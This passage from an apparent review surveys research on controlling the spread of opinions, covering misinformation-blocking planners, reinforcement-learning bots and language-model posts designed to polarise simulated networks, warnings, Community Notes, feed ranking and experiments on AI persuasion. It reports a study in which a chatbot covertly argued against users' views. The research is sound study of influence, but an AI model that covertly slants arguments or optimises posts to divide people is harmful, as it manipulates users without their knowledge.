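| Few people at risk in the next step | 16.1% | 8.4% | 6.0% |
| Few at risk and a small rise in the misinformed | 16.1% | 8.4% | 6.0% |
| Few at risk and a quick end | 16.1% | 8.4% | 6.0% |
| A small rise in the misinformed | 24.8% | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| A quick end | 29.6% | 9.7% | 6.0% |

Rewarding speed alone worked badly when the planner could block only one person per step, because a rumour can also end quickly by running out of people to reach. Surprisingly, the fifth reward did much worse than counting the people at risk, even though it matches the outcome in the table exactly, since the rises over a whole run add up to the final share misinformed minus the starting share. The count probably gives the program an earlier and clearer signal that misinformation is about to spread.

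The second reward is also the most practical. To calculate it, a planner needs to know only who is misinformed and who their contacts are, whereas the first requires knowing the state of everyone in the network. The two differ by at most 0.2 percentage points.

When the planner blocks three people per step, the reward makes no difference, because the planner can protect only three of the four people at risk at the start and the fourth becomes misinformed. On average, three people are then misinformed, or 6% of the 50.

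Muppasani and colleagues compare the planners mainly with one another. In this version of the model every unprotected contact becomes misinformed, so 16% is a large improvement on doing nothing, which would misinform everybody in a connected network. These comparisons do not show whether a learned planner beats a simple rule, such as blocking the at-risk person with the most unprotected contacts.

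When trust also varied by degrees, the reinforcement-learning planners kept the misinformed share between 4% and 5%, even with only one person blocked per step. The share started at about 4%, so the misinformation hardly spread. The cut-off at −0.95 is probably part of the reason. Someone who moves halfway towards −1 at each exposure needs five exposures to cross it from 0, which gives the planner plenty of time to act. People who had moved to −0.9 would also not be counted as misinformed. The supervised planner did far worse in this setting, at 37%.

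The planners trained on ten-person networks also worked on larger ones, though with very uneven results. With one person misinformed at the start and one person blocked per step, the planner that counted people at risk ended with 53% misinformed in a karate club of 34 members, 45% in a Facebook network of 250 people and 1% in a sparse network of 2,000. Blocking five people per step cut these figures to 7%, 16% and 0.2%. Some of the networks used links from real data, but the spread of misinformation was simulated in every case.

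Muppasani and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could use such a planner against the people trying to correct misinformation.

### Accounts that set out to divide

Other planners aim to push people apart rather than towards one position. Selmic's group at Concordia University in Montreal has worked on both goals. Zareer and Selmic (2023), in *Modeling Control Agents in Social Media Networks Using Reinforcement Learning*, gave each simulated person a private opinion and an expressed one, which can differ under social pressure. Their controlled accounts tried to bring others to a chosen opinion while seeing only the opinions their own contacts expressed. Zareer and Selmic also mention an earlier simulation in which bots making up 2% to 4% of a network were enough to sway every opinion in it. That is far below the 25% tipping point in Centola's naming experiment, so such figures depend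 strongly on the model.

Their later paper, *Maximizing Disagreement and Polarization in Social Media Networks using Double Deep Q-Learning*, reversed the aim. Education News Canada (2025) reports that the researchers used data from roughly four million Twitter accounts with identified opinions on vaccination. Artificial intelligence decided where to position the hostile accounts. According to The Link's *AI-fuelled polarization can amplify division, researchers and activists warn*, the program could learn from follower counts and recent posts, without private data. The article gives no figure for how much polarisation rose. The accounts acted in a simulation, so the study is evidence that a program can find influential positions from public data, but weak evidence about how real users would respond.

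Coppolillo and Manco (2025), in *Disrupting Networks*, also addressed how to write the message. They measured "disruption" as the sum of polarisation and disagreement. Polarisation is the total squared distance of opinions from their average, and disagreement is the total squared difference in opinion between connected people.

Coppolillo and Manco first proved that disruption cannot rise in the basic Friedkin-Johnsen model, where people stay partly attached to their initial opinions. In the earlier example, Anna and Ben's move from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.4 and 0.6 cuts disruption from 0.54 to 0.06. To make a rise possible, they assumed that connected people on opposite sides of an issue push each other away. Much of the rise they report therefore comes from this assumption and occurs without any manipulation.

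The planner then controls one account and knows every opinion, every link and how easily each person is influenced. Coppolillo and Manco proved that the most disruptive opinion for that account is always at one end of the scale. They trained a small language model to write posts that a stance-detection program would score close to the chosen extreme.

A single manipulated account had much less effect in networks of thousands of people than in a network of 100. In one simulated network of 100 people, disruption rose from 220 to 1,755 through mutual repulsion alone and to 4,901 with the manipulated account. On a network of 7,589 Twitter users who had discussed Brexit, the manipulated account raised disruption by only about 0.3% over repulsion alone, and on an Italian referendum network by about 0.2%.

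The absolute scores are unreliable. With opinions between −1 and 1, disruption as defined cannot exceed about 2.1 million on the Brexit network, which has 532,459 links, but the reported starting score is about 4 billion. The score of 4,901 also exceeds the limit of about 4,100 for its network.

The experiment had no human readers. It calculated each post's effect from a stance score, and the scores seem to reflect tone as much as position. The post that scored as strongly pro-Leave describes people rallying together in unity, and the one that scored as strongly "No" in the Italian referendum deplores political polarisation. Readers might well find neither post divisive. The result shows that a language model can learn to write posts that score well in a program, but the experiment did not test whether those posts would divide a real audience.

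Better-connected accounts caused more disruption on the Brexit network but less on the Italian one, so the most popular accounts are not always the most dangerous.

Language models can also simulate a network's users, as they do in PolicySim and EvoCorps. Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2026), in *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks*, placed up to six hostile accounts in simulated networks whose links and starting opinions came from Twitter and Reddit. Polarisation grew with the number of hostile accounts. Spreading these accounts across communities raised polarisation more than choosing them at random or by how well connected they were, and accounts that never changed their minds had much more effect than those that could be swayed. The countermeasures they tried reduced polarisation but generally did not return it to the level seen without an attack. The size of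 the effect varied between language models.

*Opinion Dynamics with Multiple Adversaries* (2025) studies people who misreport their own opinions to steer others. They can raise polarisation and disagreement considerably, but adding more of them sometimes lowers one of the paper's measures of disagreement.

### Seeding in real villages

Economists and network scientists have tested seeding on real people, mostly in villages, where they can randomly assign whole communities to different ways of choosing seeds. The trials concern health, farming and prizes, so they provide better evidence of how information and behaviour spread than of how political attitudes do.

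In *Using Gossips to Spread Information* (2019), Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues tested whether villagers could identify good seeds without anyone mapping the network. In 213 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka, they told a few people about a promotion with phones and cash as prizes, which anyone could enter with a free call. They chose these people at random in some villages, picked respected elders in others, and in the rest used people whom villagers had named as good at spreading news. Villages with random seeds produced about 8 calls on average, those with elders about 7, and those with the nominated "gossips" about 12.

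In a second trial, covering 521 villages in Haryana, researchers gave information about monthly vaccination camps either to randomly chosen people or to people villagers had nominated. When the recipients were nominated as good at spreading information, 22% more children were vaccinated each month than when they were chosen at random. Both groups of villages had people who received the information, so the difference comes from who those people were. The trial shows that targeting can affect a demanding behaviour such as vaccination, as well as phone calls.

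In Honduras, Christakis and others tested a simpler method. They picked people at random, asked each to name a friend, and gave the message to the friend. Friends are better connected on average, because someone with many contacts is more likely to be named. In the uneven network described earlier, a random friend has a 46% chance of being in the best-connected tenth.

The first Honduran trial, published in *The Lancet* in 2015, introduced multivitamins and chlorine for purifying water to 32 villages. Seeding through nominated friends raised vitamin uptake by about 12% compared with random seeds. Seeding through the people with the most ties required a map of the whole network but did no better than random choice for either product.

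Airoldi and Christakis published a much larger trial in *Science* in 2024, with 24,702 people in 176 villages. The researchers gave households a 22-month health education programme and varied the share of households included in each village, from none to all. They chose the households either at random or by friend nomination, and measured 117 outcomes covering knowledge, attitudes and practices. With friend nomination, fewer households had to receive the programme for a village to reach a given level of uptake. Knowledge spread more easily than behaviour, and effects reached people two steps away from a participating household.

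This design comes closest to measuring the benefit of targeting, because it varies both whom the programme reaches and how many people it reaches. But the study measured attitudes towards health practices in isolated villages, with months of repeated visits, so its results may not apply to a short online campaign on a contested subject.

### Targeting or reaching a few more people

A planner who can't map a network can seed more people instead. In the working paper *Just a Few Seeds More*, Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi proved that, for some common models of simple contagion and large classes of random networks, seeding slightly more people at random can reach more people than seeding the best possible smaller set. They found the same in simulations on several real networks, and suggest comparing the cost of targeting with the cost of a slightly wider campaign.

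The random network used earlier shows why. People in it have five contacts on average, and if each newly persuaded person persuades each contact with probability 0.4, R is 2. A message that takes off then reaches about 80% of people whoever the seeds were, so the choice of seeds affects only the chance that it takes off.

| Seeds | Chance that the message takes off |
|---|---|
| One random person | 79.7% |
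| Two random people | 95.9% |
| One person with ten contacts | 97.8% |
| Three random people | 99.2% |

Finding someone with twice the average number of contacts is therefore worth less than adding two more random people. If the probability is only 0.1, R is 0.5 and the message always fades. On average, a random seed then leads to two persuaded people, including the seed, and a seed with ten contacts leads to three.

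Targeting helps more when contacts are very unequal and the message only just fails to spread by itself. In the network where a tenth of people have 23 contacts, a probability of 0.08 gives an R of about 0.9. A well-connected seed then leads to about 19 persuaded people, a friend named by a random person to about 10, and a random person to about 5. Asking for a friend's name therefore gives more than a third of the advantage of choosing a well-connected seed.

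Whether information about the network is worth collecting then depends on the cost of reaching one more person. Sending another thousand text messages costs little, so a planner gains little from a map of the network. A 22-month household programme is expensive, so even a slight cut in the number of households can save enough to pay for asking people to name friends.

Extra random seeds are much less useful when people need to hear from several sources, since two random people in a large network rarely share a contact. In *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (2021), Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues tested this in 200 villages in Malawi. They trained two farmers in each village in a new planting technique. In some villages they used a map of the network to choose the pair, and in others the government's farm adviser chose. Most farmers needed to learn from more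 than one person before adopting, and pairs chosen with that in mind could outperform the adviser's choice.

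## Suppressing a view: warnings, corrections, friction and removal

Besides choosing whom to shield, a planner who wants to stop a message can use the social media counterparts of four epidemic measures: vaccination, treatment, fewer contacts and isolation. Each changes a different term of the SIR model.

| Against a disease | Against a view | Change in the equations |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | Warning people in advance | Fewer susceptible people at the start (lower s) |
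| Treatment | Corrections, such as fact-checks | People stop spreading sooner (higher γ) |
| Fewer contacts | Slower sharing or lower ranking | Each spreader reaches fewer people (lower β) |
| Isolation | Removing posts or accounts | Spreaders also leave at a removal rate ρ (rho) |

With removal included, the infected share changes according to

di/dt = βsi − γi − ρi

and the view spreads only if R = βs/(γ + ρ) is above 1.

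Suppose β is 0.2 and γ is 0.1 per day, so R0 is 2. A planner could protect 20% of people with warnings, cut β by 20% with friction, raise γ to 0.125 with corrections, or remove spreaders at a rate of 0.025 per day. Any one of these lowers R to 1.6, so the view still spreads, but all four together lower it to 0.85 and the view dies out.

This result depends on people losing interest on their own. If they don't, slower sharing only delays the spread, as in the Maki-Thompson model. The equations also treat seeing a claim, sharing it and believing it as one event, but most real measures affect one of these much more than the others.

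### Warnings and how fast they fade

An advance warning, which researchers call prebunking or psychological inoculation, tells people that someone may try to mislead them, shows them a weakened example of the trick and explains what is wrong with it. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) ran five experiments with 11,759 people to find out how long the protection lasts (*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*).

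In the first experiment, people read a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about human-caused global warming. Among those who got no warning, the average estimate of the share of scientists who agree fell from 84% to 80%. Among those who read a warning first, it rose from 85% to 92%. The other experiments used a game or a short video about common tricks and tested whether people could spot misleading posts.

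The table gives the gap between warned and unwarned people in standard deviations, where 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.8 as large. The reminder came after eight or nine days.

| Format | Immediately | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | Not detectable | Not detectable |
| Video | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.44 |

The text's effect fell by about half in the first eight days and then faded more slowly. According to the paper's discussion, the video's effect disappeared within two weeks, but there was still an effect in the paper's own comparison at 29 days. The best predictor of how long the warning worked was how much of it people remembered. A reminder of how the trick works helped, while one that only stressed the danger did little.

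A warning is therefore like a weak vaccine that wears off. *IPSR Model* (2025), a rumour model that includes prebunking, also treats the resistance as partial and temporary. Suppose a warning makes each person 20% less likely to take up a view with an R0 of 2. Even if everyone receives the warning, R falls only to 1.6, which is too high for herd immunity, and the view still reaches 64% of people, compared with 80% without the warning.

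These experiments show that warnings can change beliefs about a fact and help people recognise manipulation. They did not measure what people share on a real platform. The review *Countering Misinformation* treats it as an open question whether laboratory results carry over to real life.

### Corrections that arrive late

Through X's Community Notes system, volunteers write notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes. X displays a note only if enough people with differing views rate it helpful.

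*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) followed 40,078 posts from 2023 for which volunteers had proposed notes. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. For each of these, the researchers estimated what would have happened without the note by combining data from similar posts whose notes never appeared.

| | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's whole life |
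|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

The two columns differ because notes arrive late. Judging by the figures, about three quarters of reposts came before the note. Notes that appeared within 12 hours cut a post's total reposts by 25%, while those that took more than 47 hours cut them by 0.1%. Posts with very late notes got more views and replies than expected, perhaps because the note drew attention to an old post.

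Such delays are normal. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports that for health posts the median time to the first note was 10.4 hours, and raters took another 7.2 hours to reach a verdict. About 88% of notes never received enough ratings for a verdict. Yet *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that over 99% of the noted posts it studied had a reply correcting them before anyone wrote the first note.

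An early note can reduce total sharing by a larger percentage than it reduces each reader's chance of sharing. In X's own test, notes made users 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost a post. Suppose each sharer prompts 0.5 further shares on average. The later shares then add up to 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1 per existing sharer. If a note cuts that average by 30%, to 0.35, the total falls to 0.54, a drop of 46%. Slaughter and colleagues also found that posts with notes spread in shorter chains than posts that grew by the same amount without notes.

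There is less evidence on belief. Slaughter and colleagues caution that people may still agree with a post but be less willing to show it, although an internal analysis by X found that readers who saw a note agreed less with the post. The research summary in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that fact-checks and warning labels often reduce belief only modestly, and that people frequently keep drawing conclusions from a claim after a correction.

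Notes also seem to have little effect on the users they correct. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared users whose posts received a displayed note with users whose similar posts had notes that stayed hidden. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review, cites studies in which corrected users posted less overall, but this does not show that they posted fewer falsehoods. A note is therefore more like a cut in β for a single post than a treatment, which should cure the infected person.

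### Changing what people see

A platform can lower β by ranking some posts lower, without deleting any. The evidence on attitudes is best for this measure because researchers have randomly assigned people to different feeds and then surveyed them.

None of the changes tested in the first large experiments had a detectable effect on polarisation. In this series of studies with Meta, described in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), Facebook or Instagram users saw posts in chronological order, fewer reshared posts or less from like-minded sources.

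In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) targeted hostile content more directly. They recruited 1,256 X users to install a browser extension. A language model scored political posts for eight kinds of content, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts containing at least four. The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days, then altered them for a week.

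People who saw 91% fewer flagged posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100, while people who saw 23% more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with about three years of change in American public feeling. The uncertainty range for the first result runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be very small. They surveyed people just after the experiment, so the study doesn't show how long the change lasted.

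Stray and colleagues then tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. Some moved up posts likely to appeal to both sides, and one added news from credible sources. Taken together, the rankings narrowed the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other by 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence.

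If exposure simply added up, as in Hochreiter and Waldhauser's model, months of treatment should have a much larger effect than a week. The effects were similar in size, which fits a model with forgetting better, although the two experiments changed different content. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so participants could still see their usual feeds on their phones.

Removing an influence doesn't always undo its effects. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment on X. Users who switched from a chronological feed to X's algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. Users who switched the other way showed no comparable change. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after switching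 it off. In SIR terms, lowering β does not remove the contacts people gained while it was high.

### Removal and the combined model

Removing a post prevents anyone else from seeing it there, but does not change the minds of people who have already seen it. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known estimates of what removal could achieve. It fitted a model to 10.5 million tweets about false or misleading stories from the 2020 US election, covering 454 bursts of activity.

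The model works in steps of five minutes. It tracks a quantity v, for virality, which represents how visible a story is across Twitter:

expected posts(t) = exp(a + b·v(t − 1))

v(t) = δe^(−λt)·v(t − 1) + ln F(t − 1)

F(t − 1) is the total number of followers of everyone who posted in the previous step, so a post by a large account raises virality more. The factor δe^(−λt) makes virality fade as people tire of the story. The constants a and b set the background level of posting and the effect of virality. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimated the constants separately for each burst, then changed one part of the model at a time:

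- Removal sets the number of posts to zero after a delay.
- A "circuit breaker", such as ending algorithmic promotion, multiplies v by a number below 1.
- A nudge, such as a prompt to think about accuracy, multiplies every follower count by a number below 1.
- A ban deletes particular accounts from the simulation.

| Measure | Fall in total posts |
|---|---|
| Remove every post on a story after 30 minutes | 93.8% |
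| Remove every post on a story after four hours | 55.6% |
| Cut virality by 10% after four hours | 45.3% |
| Nudge that cuts sharing by 10% | 26.4% |
| Ban verified accounts after three false stories | 12.7% |
| Modest combination | 53.3% |
| Stronger combination | 63.0% |

In the modest combination, the circuit breaker applies to 5% of content and starts after two hours. Twitter removes a fifth of that content after four hours. A 10% nudge applies to all users. Accounts that Twitter had banned by early 2021 stay banned, and the three-strikes rule covers verified accounts and those with more than 100,000 followers.

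In the model, the circuit breaker can have a large effect because v is in an exponent. If b·v is 5 and a is 0, the expected number of posts in the next five minutes is 148. Cutting v by 10% lowers that to 90, a fall of 39%. Showing a story to 10% fewer people on a real platform would probably reduce posts by much less.

The combined effect also seems to be about what the measures would produce if they acted independently. On their own, the nudge, the existing bans and the three-strikes rule cut posts by 26.4%, 30% and 12.7%. If these effects were independent, 0.736 × 0.70 × 0.873 = 45% of posts would remain, a fall of 55%, which is close to the 53.3% in the full simulation. The 30% for existing bans may be a misprint, since the interval given for it runs from 10.2% to 22.7%. A figure in the middle of that interval would make the expected fall 46%. Several small measures are therefore useful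 together, but the model shows no sudden collapse like the one in the SIR example above.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues modelled sharing and deliberately left out beliefs, which they expect to spread by complex contagion. They identified posts by search terms, so their totals probably include some that mocked or corrected the stories. Their simulated total of 10.8 million posts was close to the real 10.4 million, but nobody has tested the measures on Twitter at that scale.

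The least realistic part of the model is that the platform can act within hours or minutes, whereas Community Notes on health posts typically take most of a day. *Understanding and countering the spread of conspiracy theories in social networks*, which models the hashtag linking 5G to the coronavirus, also found that fact-checking works mainly early on. Deleting tweets had a moderate effect that depended less on timing.

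### Adding ranking to the model

The 2022 model has no network and no feed algorithm. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) adds both. One part of its model determines which politicians' and news outlets' posts each user sees, and the other determines which of those the user retweets. The model was fitted to the Italian debate on Twitter from 2018 to 2022. In 54 of 55 months, it described the month better than repeating the previous month's retweets did. The exception was March 2020, when the pandemic reached Italy.

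They then simulated three measures applied to everyone: prebunking, accuracy prompts and a chronological feed. For prebunking they used the strongest effect from a YouTube field trial, equivalent to raising a success rate from 50% to about 56%. For accuracy prompts they used a 10% cut in the sharing of misinformation. They assumed that prebunking and prompts affect only unreliable sources.

Prebunking lowered retweets by 1.6 per user per month, accuracy prompts by 0.3 and the chronological feed by 1.5. Only the chronological feed made the audiences of different politicians and outlets overlap more, and it did so in every simulation. Pisani and colleagues conclude that changing what people see affects the structure of the debate more than changing how they respond.

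Part of that difference comes from the set-up, in which the feed affects all sources and the warnings affect only a few. Simulated users also can't retweet anyone they didn't retweet the month before, so the model cannot show a new source gaining an audience. Making an audience less divided doesn't necessarily change its opinions, as the experiments with Meta showed.

### Tuning friction to calm a crowd

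Wang, Hill and Herrmann (2026), in *Risk-aware Flow Tuning for Collective Emotion in Social Media*, leave opinions aside and try to control mood. They simulate a platform using Twitter data on COVID-19 and mpox, with posts spreading by the independent cascade that Kempe and colleagues used. Each user has a mood between −1 and 1, which changes at each step:

new mood = old mood − sensitivity × negative posts seen + ξ × corrective or positive comments seen + chance

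The constant ξ (xi) sets how much each such comment helps. The platform has two controls for each group of users, friction and balance, both ranging from 0 to 1. Friction lowers the chance that a post passes from one person to the next and makes users wait before they see the same topic again. Balance moves corrective and positive comments up the feed.

A reinforcement-learning program adjusts both. Its objective penalises the peak share of negative posts, how long that share stays above a limit, and shifts in moods away from their normal distribution. It must also keep engagement above a minimum.

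| Method | Peak share of negative posts | Total excess above the limit | Departure from normal moods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction and balance | 0.237 | 1.08 | 0.25 |
| Removing selected users | 0.283 | 1.84 | 0.78 |
| Ranking all negative topics lower | 0.418 | 3.67 | 0.81 |

With friction alone, the departure from normal moods was 0.75, and with balance alone it was 0.30. Friction therefore limits the spread, while balance improves moods. But the improvement in moods follows largely from the mood equation, in which every positive comment helps by assumption. Real people might find cheerful replies to bad news irritating.

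Wang and colleagues present the method as regulating the flow of posts without inspecting their content, but balance still requires someone to decide which comments count as corrective or positive. Whether a platform should manage its users' moods at all is a separate question. They recommend starting with small, reversible trials.

### Side effects

Warnings can make people doubt true news as well as false news, as Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) reported in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*. Warnings can do more harm than good because most news people see is true. Suppose 5 out of 100 stories are false, and a warning lowers belief in false stories by 10 percentage points and in true ones by 2. An average reader then rejects 0.5 more false stories and 1.9 more true ones.

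The design of the warning may matter. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports an experiment in which 851 US adults began a survey and read one of several briefings or none. Briefings on the strategies behind misinformation improved judgement without making people more cynical. However, 15% of people in those groups dropped out, compared with 8% in the others, and those who left may have been the least patient readers.

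Removal can push people to other platforms, which a single-platform model such as that of Bak-Coleman and colleagues does not capture. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) studied two communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit banned them. Both became less active and attracted fewer newcomers, but members of one, a forum for Donald Trump's supporters, showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation. In epidemic terms, isolation reduced contacts, but some of the remaining cases became more severe.

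Backfire, in which a correction strengthens the belief it targets, has proved much rarer than researchers first thought. Nyhan and Reifler reported it in 2010 among conservatives who read a correction about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Wood and Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people and found no case of it. Those experiments used factual corrections, so they don't show whether legal threats or account bans provoke the backlash that Hochreiter and Waldhauser expected from the use of force.

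## What AI persuasion and real campaigns achieve

Every model needs a figure for how much a message changes the recipient's opinion. Modellers usually assume one, as Kandhway and Kuri did for the strength of their campaign, but randomised experiments can measure it. Many recent experiments use chatbots, which can hold thousands of comparable conversations.

### One conversation

In text conversations, AI models now change people's minds more than expert human persuaders do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an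 AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how much further each kind of persuader moved people's ratings than the control chat did.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen crowd workers | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers among 1,154 crowd workers | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
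| AI | About 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had picked the topics themselves. All the groups except the randomly chosen crowd workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Among people who began by opposing the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI came to support it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group.

The AI's advantage came from the amount it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut the checkable factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims persuaded more. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well, and people's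 suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. This shows that the AI's advantage extends to behaviour, but the sums were tiny, and the result may not carry over to large or regular donations.

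### What makes a model more persuasive

An earlier study tested which features of a model matter most. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared 19 language models on 707 political issues. Several changes raised the average shift in opinion:

- Training a model with ten times the computing power added about 1.6 points.
- An instruction to rely on facts and evidence gave a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be persuasive.
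- Giving the model personal information about the user added only 0.4 points.
- Choosing each reply with a second, specially trained model added 2.3 points to freely available models.

The last method is an optimisation of the kind that Hochreiter and Waldhauser imagined, but its scores are based on data from real people. The researchers trained the second model on 56,283 conversations in which they had measured how far each person's opinion moved. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small model from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger commercial one. The method optimises a single conversation and ignores whether the person then influences anyone else.

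The changes that made AI models more persuasive also made them less accurate. An algorithm that scores only the change in opinion does not penalise false claims, so its objective would also have to include accuracy to discourage them.

In these experiments, personal information made messages only slightly more persuasive, and a planner would gain far more from a well-chosen general instruction than from a database of voters. This matters for campaigns because much of the worry about AI concerns messages tailored to each voter.

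### How fast the effect fades

A month after the conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. When researchers in the 2026 experiments contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect, originally 7.3 points, was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

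Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found that persuasive effects faded similarly. Their chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the same college fees as other residents of their state. Support rose by about 13 percentage points immediately and was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. A three-minute video of a teacher making the case was equally persuasive, and the chatbot was as effective when it presented itself as a human as when it presented itself as an AI.

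These figures do not fit the constant recovery rate γ of an epidemic model. If people lost about 60% of the effect every month, about 1% would remain after five months, but 14% remained in the 2026 follow-up, after five months or more. The two studies used different models and topics, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the effect fades quickly while a small part lasts. A planner who estimated γ from the first month would conclude too early that the campaign's effect had ended, and one who measured only the immediate effect would greatly overestimate the campaign's long-term effect.

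Beliefs in conspiracy theories seem to change more durably. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, describes a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 20%. The reduction was still there two months later. On a scale from 0 to 100, a 20% fall would take someone from 80 to 64, so they would still believe the theory more than doubt it. However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which models persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

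Researchers know less about whether the effects of repeated messages accumulate. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of one short article or video clip can last up to a week. They also concluded that detecting the combined effect of several doses of partisan media would require an experiment with an unrealistic number of participants. There is therefore little direct evidence for choosing between a model in which exposure accumulates and one in which people forget it.

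### Eight weeks of covert argument

A chatbot that people use every day can deliver many doses. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built such a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered US voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they divided the users at random into three groups for the next eight weeks:

- One group's chatbot argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.
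- A second group used an unmodified chatbot.
- A third group also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 and 21 percentage points respectively. The 1-point shift has an uncertainty range of −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on that question could be zero. The 21-point shift was measured in a survey straight after the conversation, with no later follow-up. If the effect faded as it did in the 2025 study, about 8 points would remain after a month.

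Covert argument had little effect, partly because basic income rarely came up. The researchers had chosen the subject because it relates to jobs, money and automation, and partway through they added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Even so, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was meant to persuade never encountered the subject.

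Even among users who received at least one persuasive message because of the experiment, the estimated shift was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users whose earlier chats offered the most openings received 2.4 times as many of these messages as those with the fewest, but their attitudes shifted no more. The messages may have been too short, since the chatbot wrote about 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

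Although the arguments were discreet, users who received them rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A campaign that pushes harder through a chatbot may therefore lose part of its audience, an effect that the optimal control models leave out.

The result gives a rough value for the pull towards a target in the models that Estrada and colleagues review. Users' opinions moved 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or 1.25% of its length. For someone who starts half the scale away from the target, that closes 2.5% of the gap in eight weeks. At that speed, k, the time the gap takes to shrink by a factor of about 2.7, is around six years, compared with the ten weeks assumed in the earlier worked example.

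Some features of the experiment probably raised the effect, since most people have no strong views on basic income and the researchers paid participants to hold ten conversations a week. Others may have lowered it, since the chatbot followed a single added instruction to be discreet, whereas a company could train its model to persuade or slant its sources on many subjects at once. Velez and colleagues point out that outside auditors could detect a broader slant more easily.

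### From one conversation to a population

The lasting effect of a campaign is roughly

people changed = people reached × direct effect × share that lasts

Onward spread, if there is any, multiplies this by the factor 1/(1 − R) from the earlier campaign example.

Suppose a campaign in a city of a million adults wants to raise support for the policy on college fees, using a chatbot as persuasive as the one in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The campaign must first get people to talk to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues advertised a conversation with a chatbot on platforms owned by Meta, Facebook's parent company, and offered a payment of $1 for taking part. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, 73 (0.88%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

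| Step | Assumption | People |
|---|---|---|
| See the advert | Everyone | 1,000,000 |
| Hold a conversation | 0.88% of them | 8,800 |
| Become supporters | 13 points | 1,150 |
| Remain supporters after five weeks | 5 points | 440 |
| Total with onward spread | R = 0.3 | 630 |

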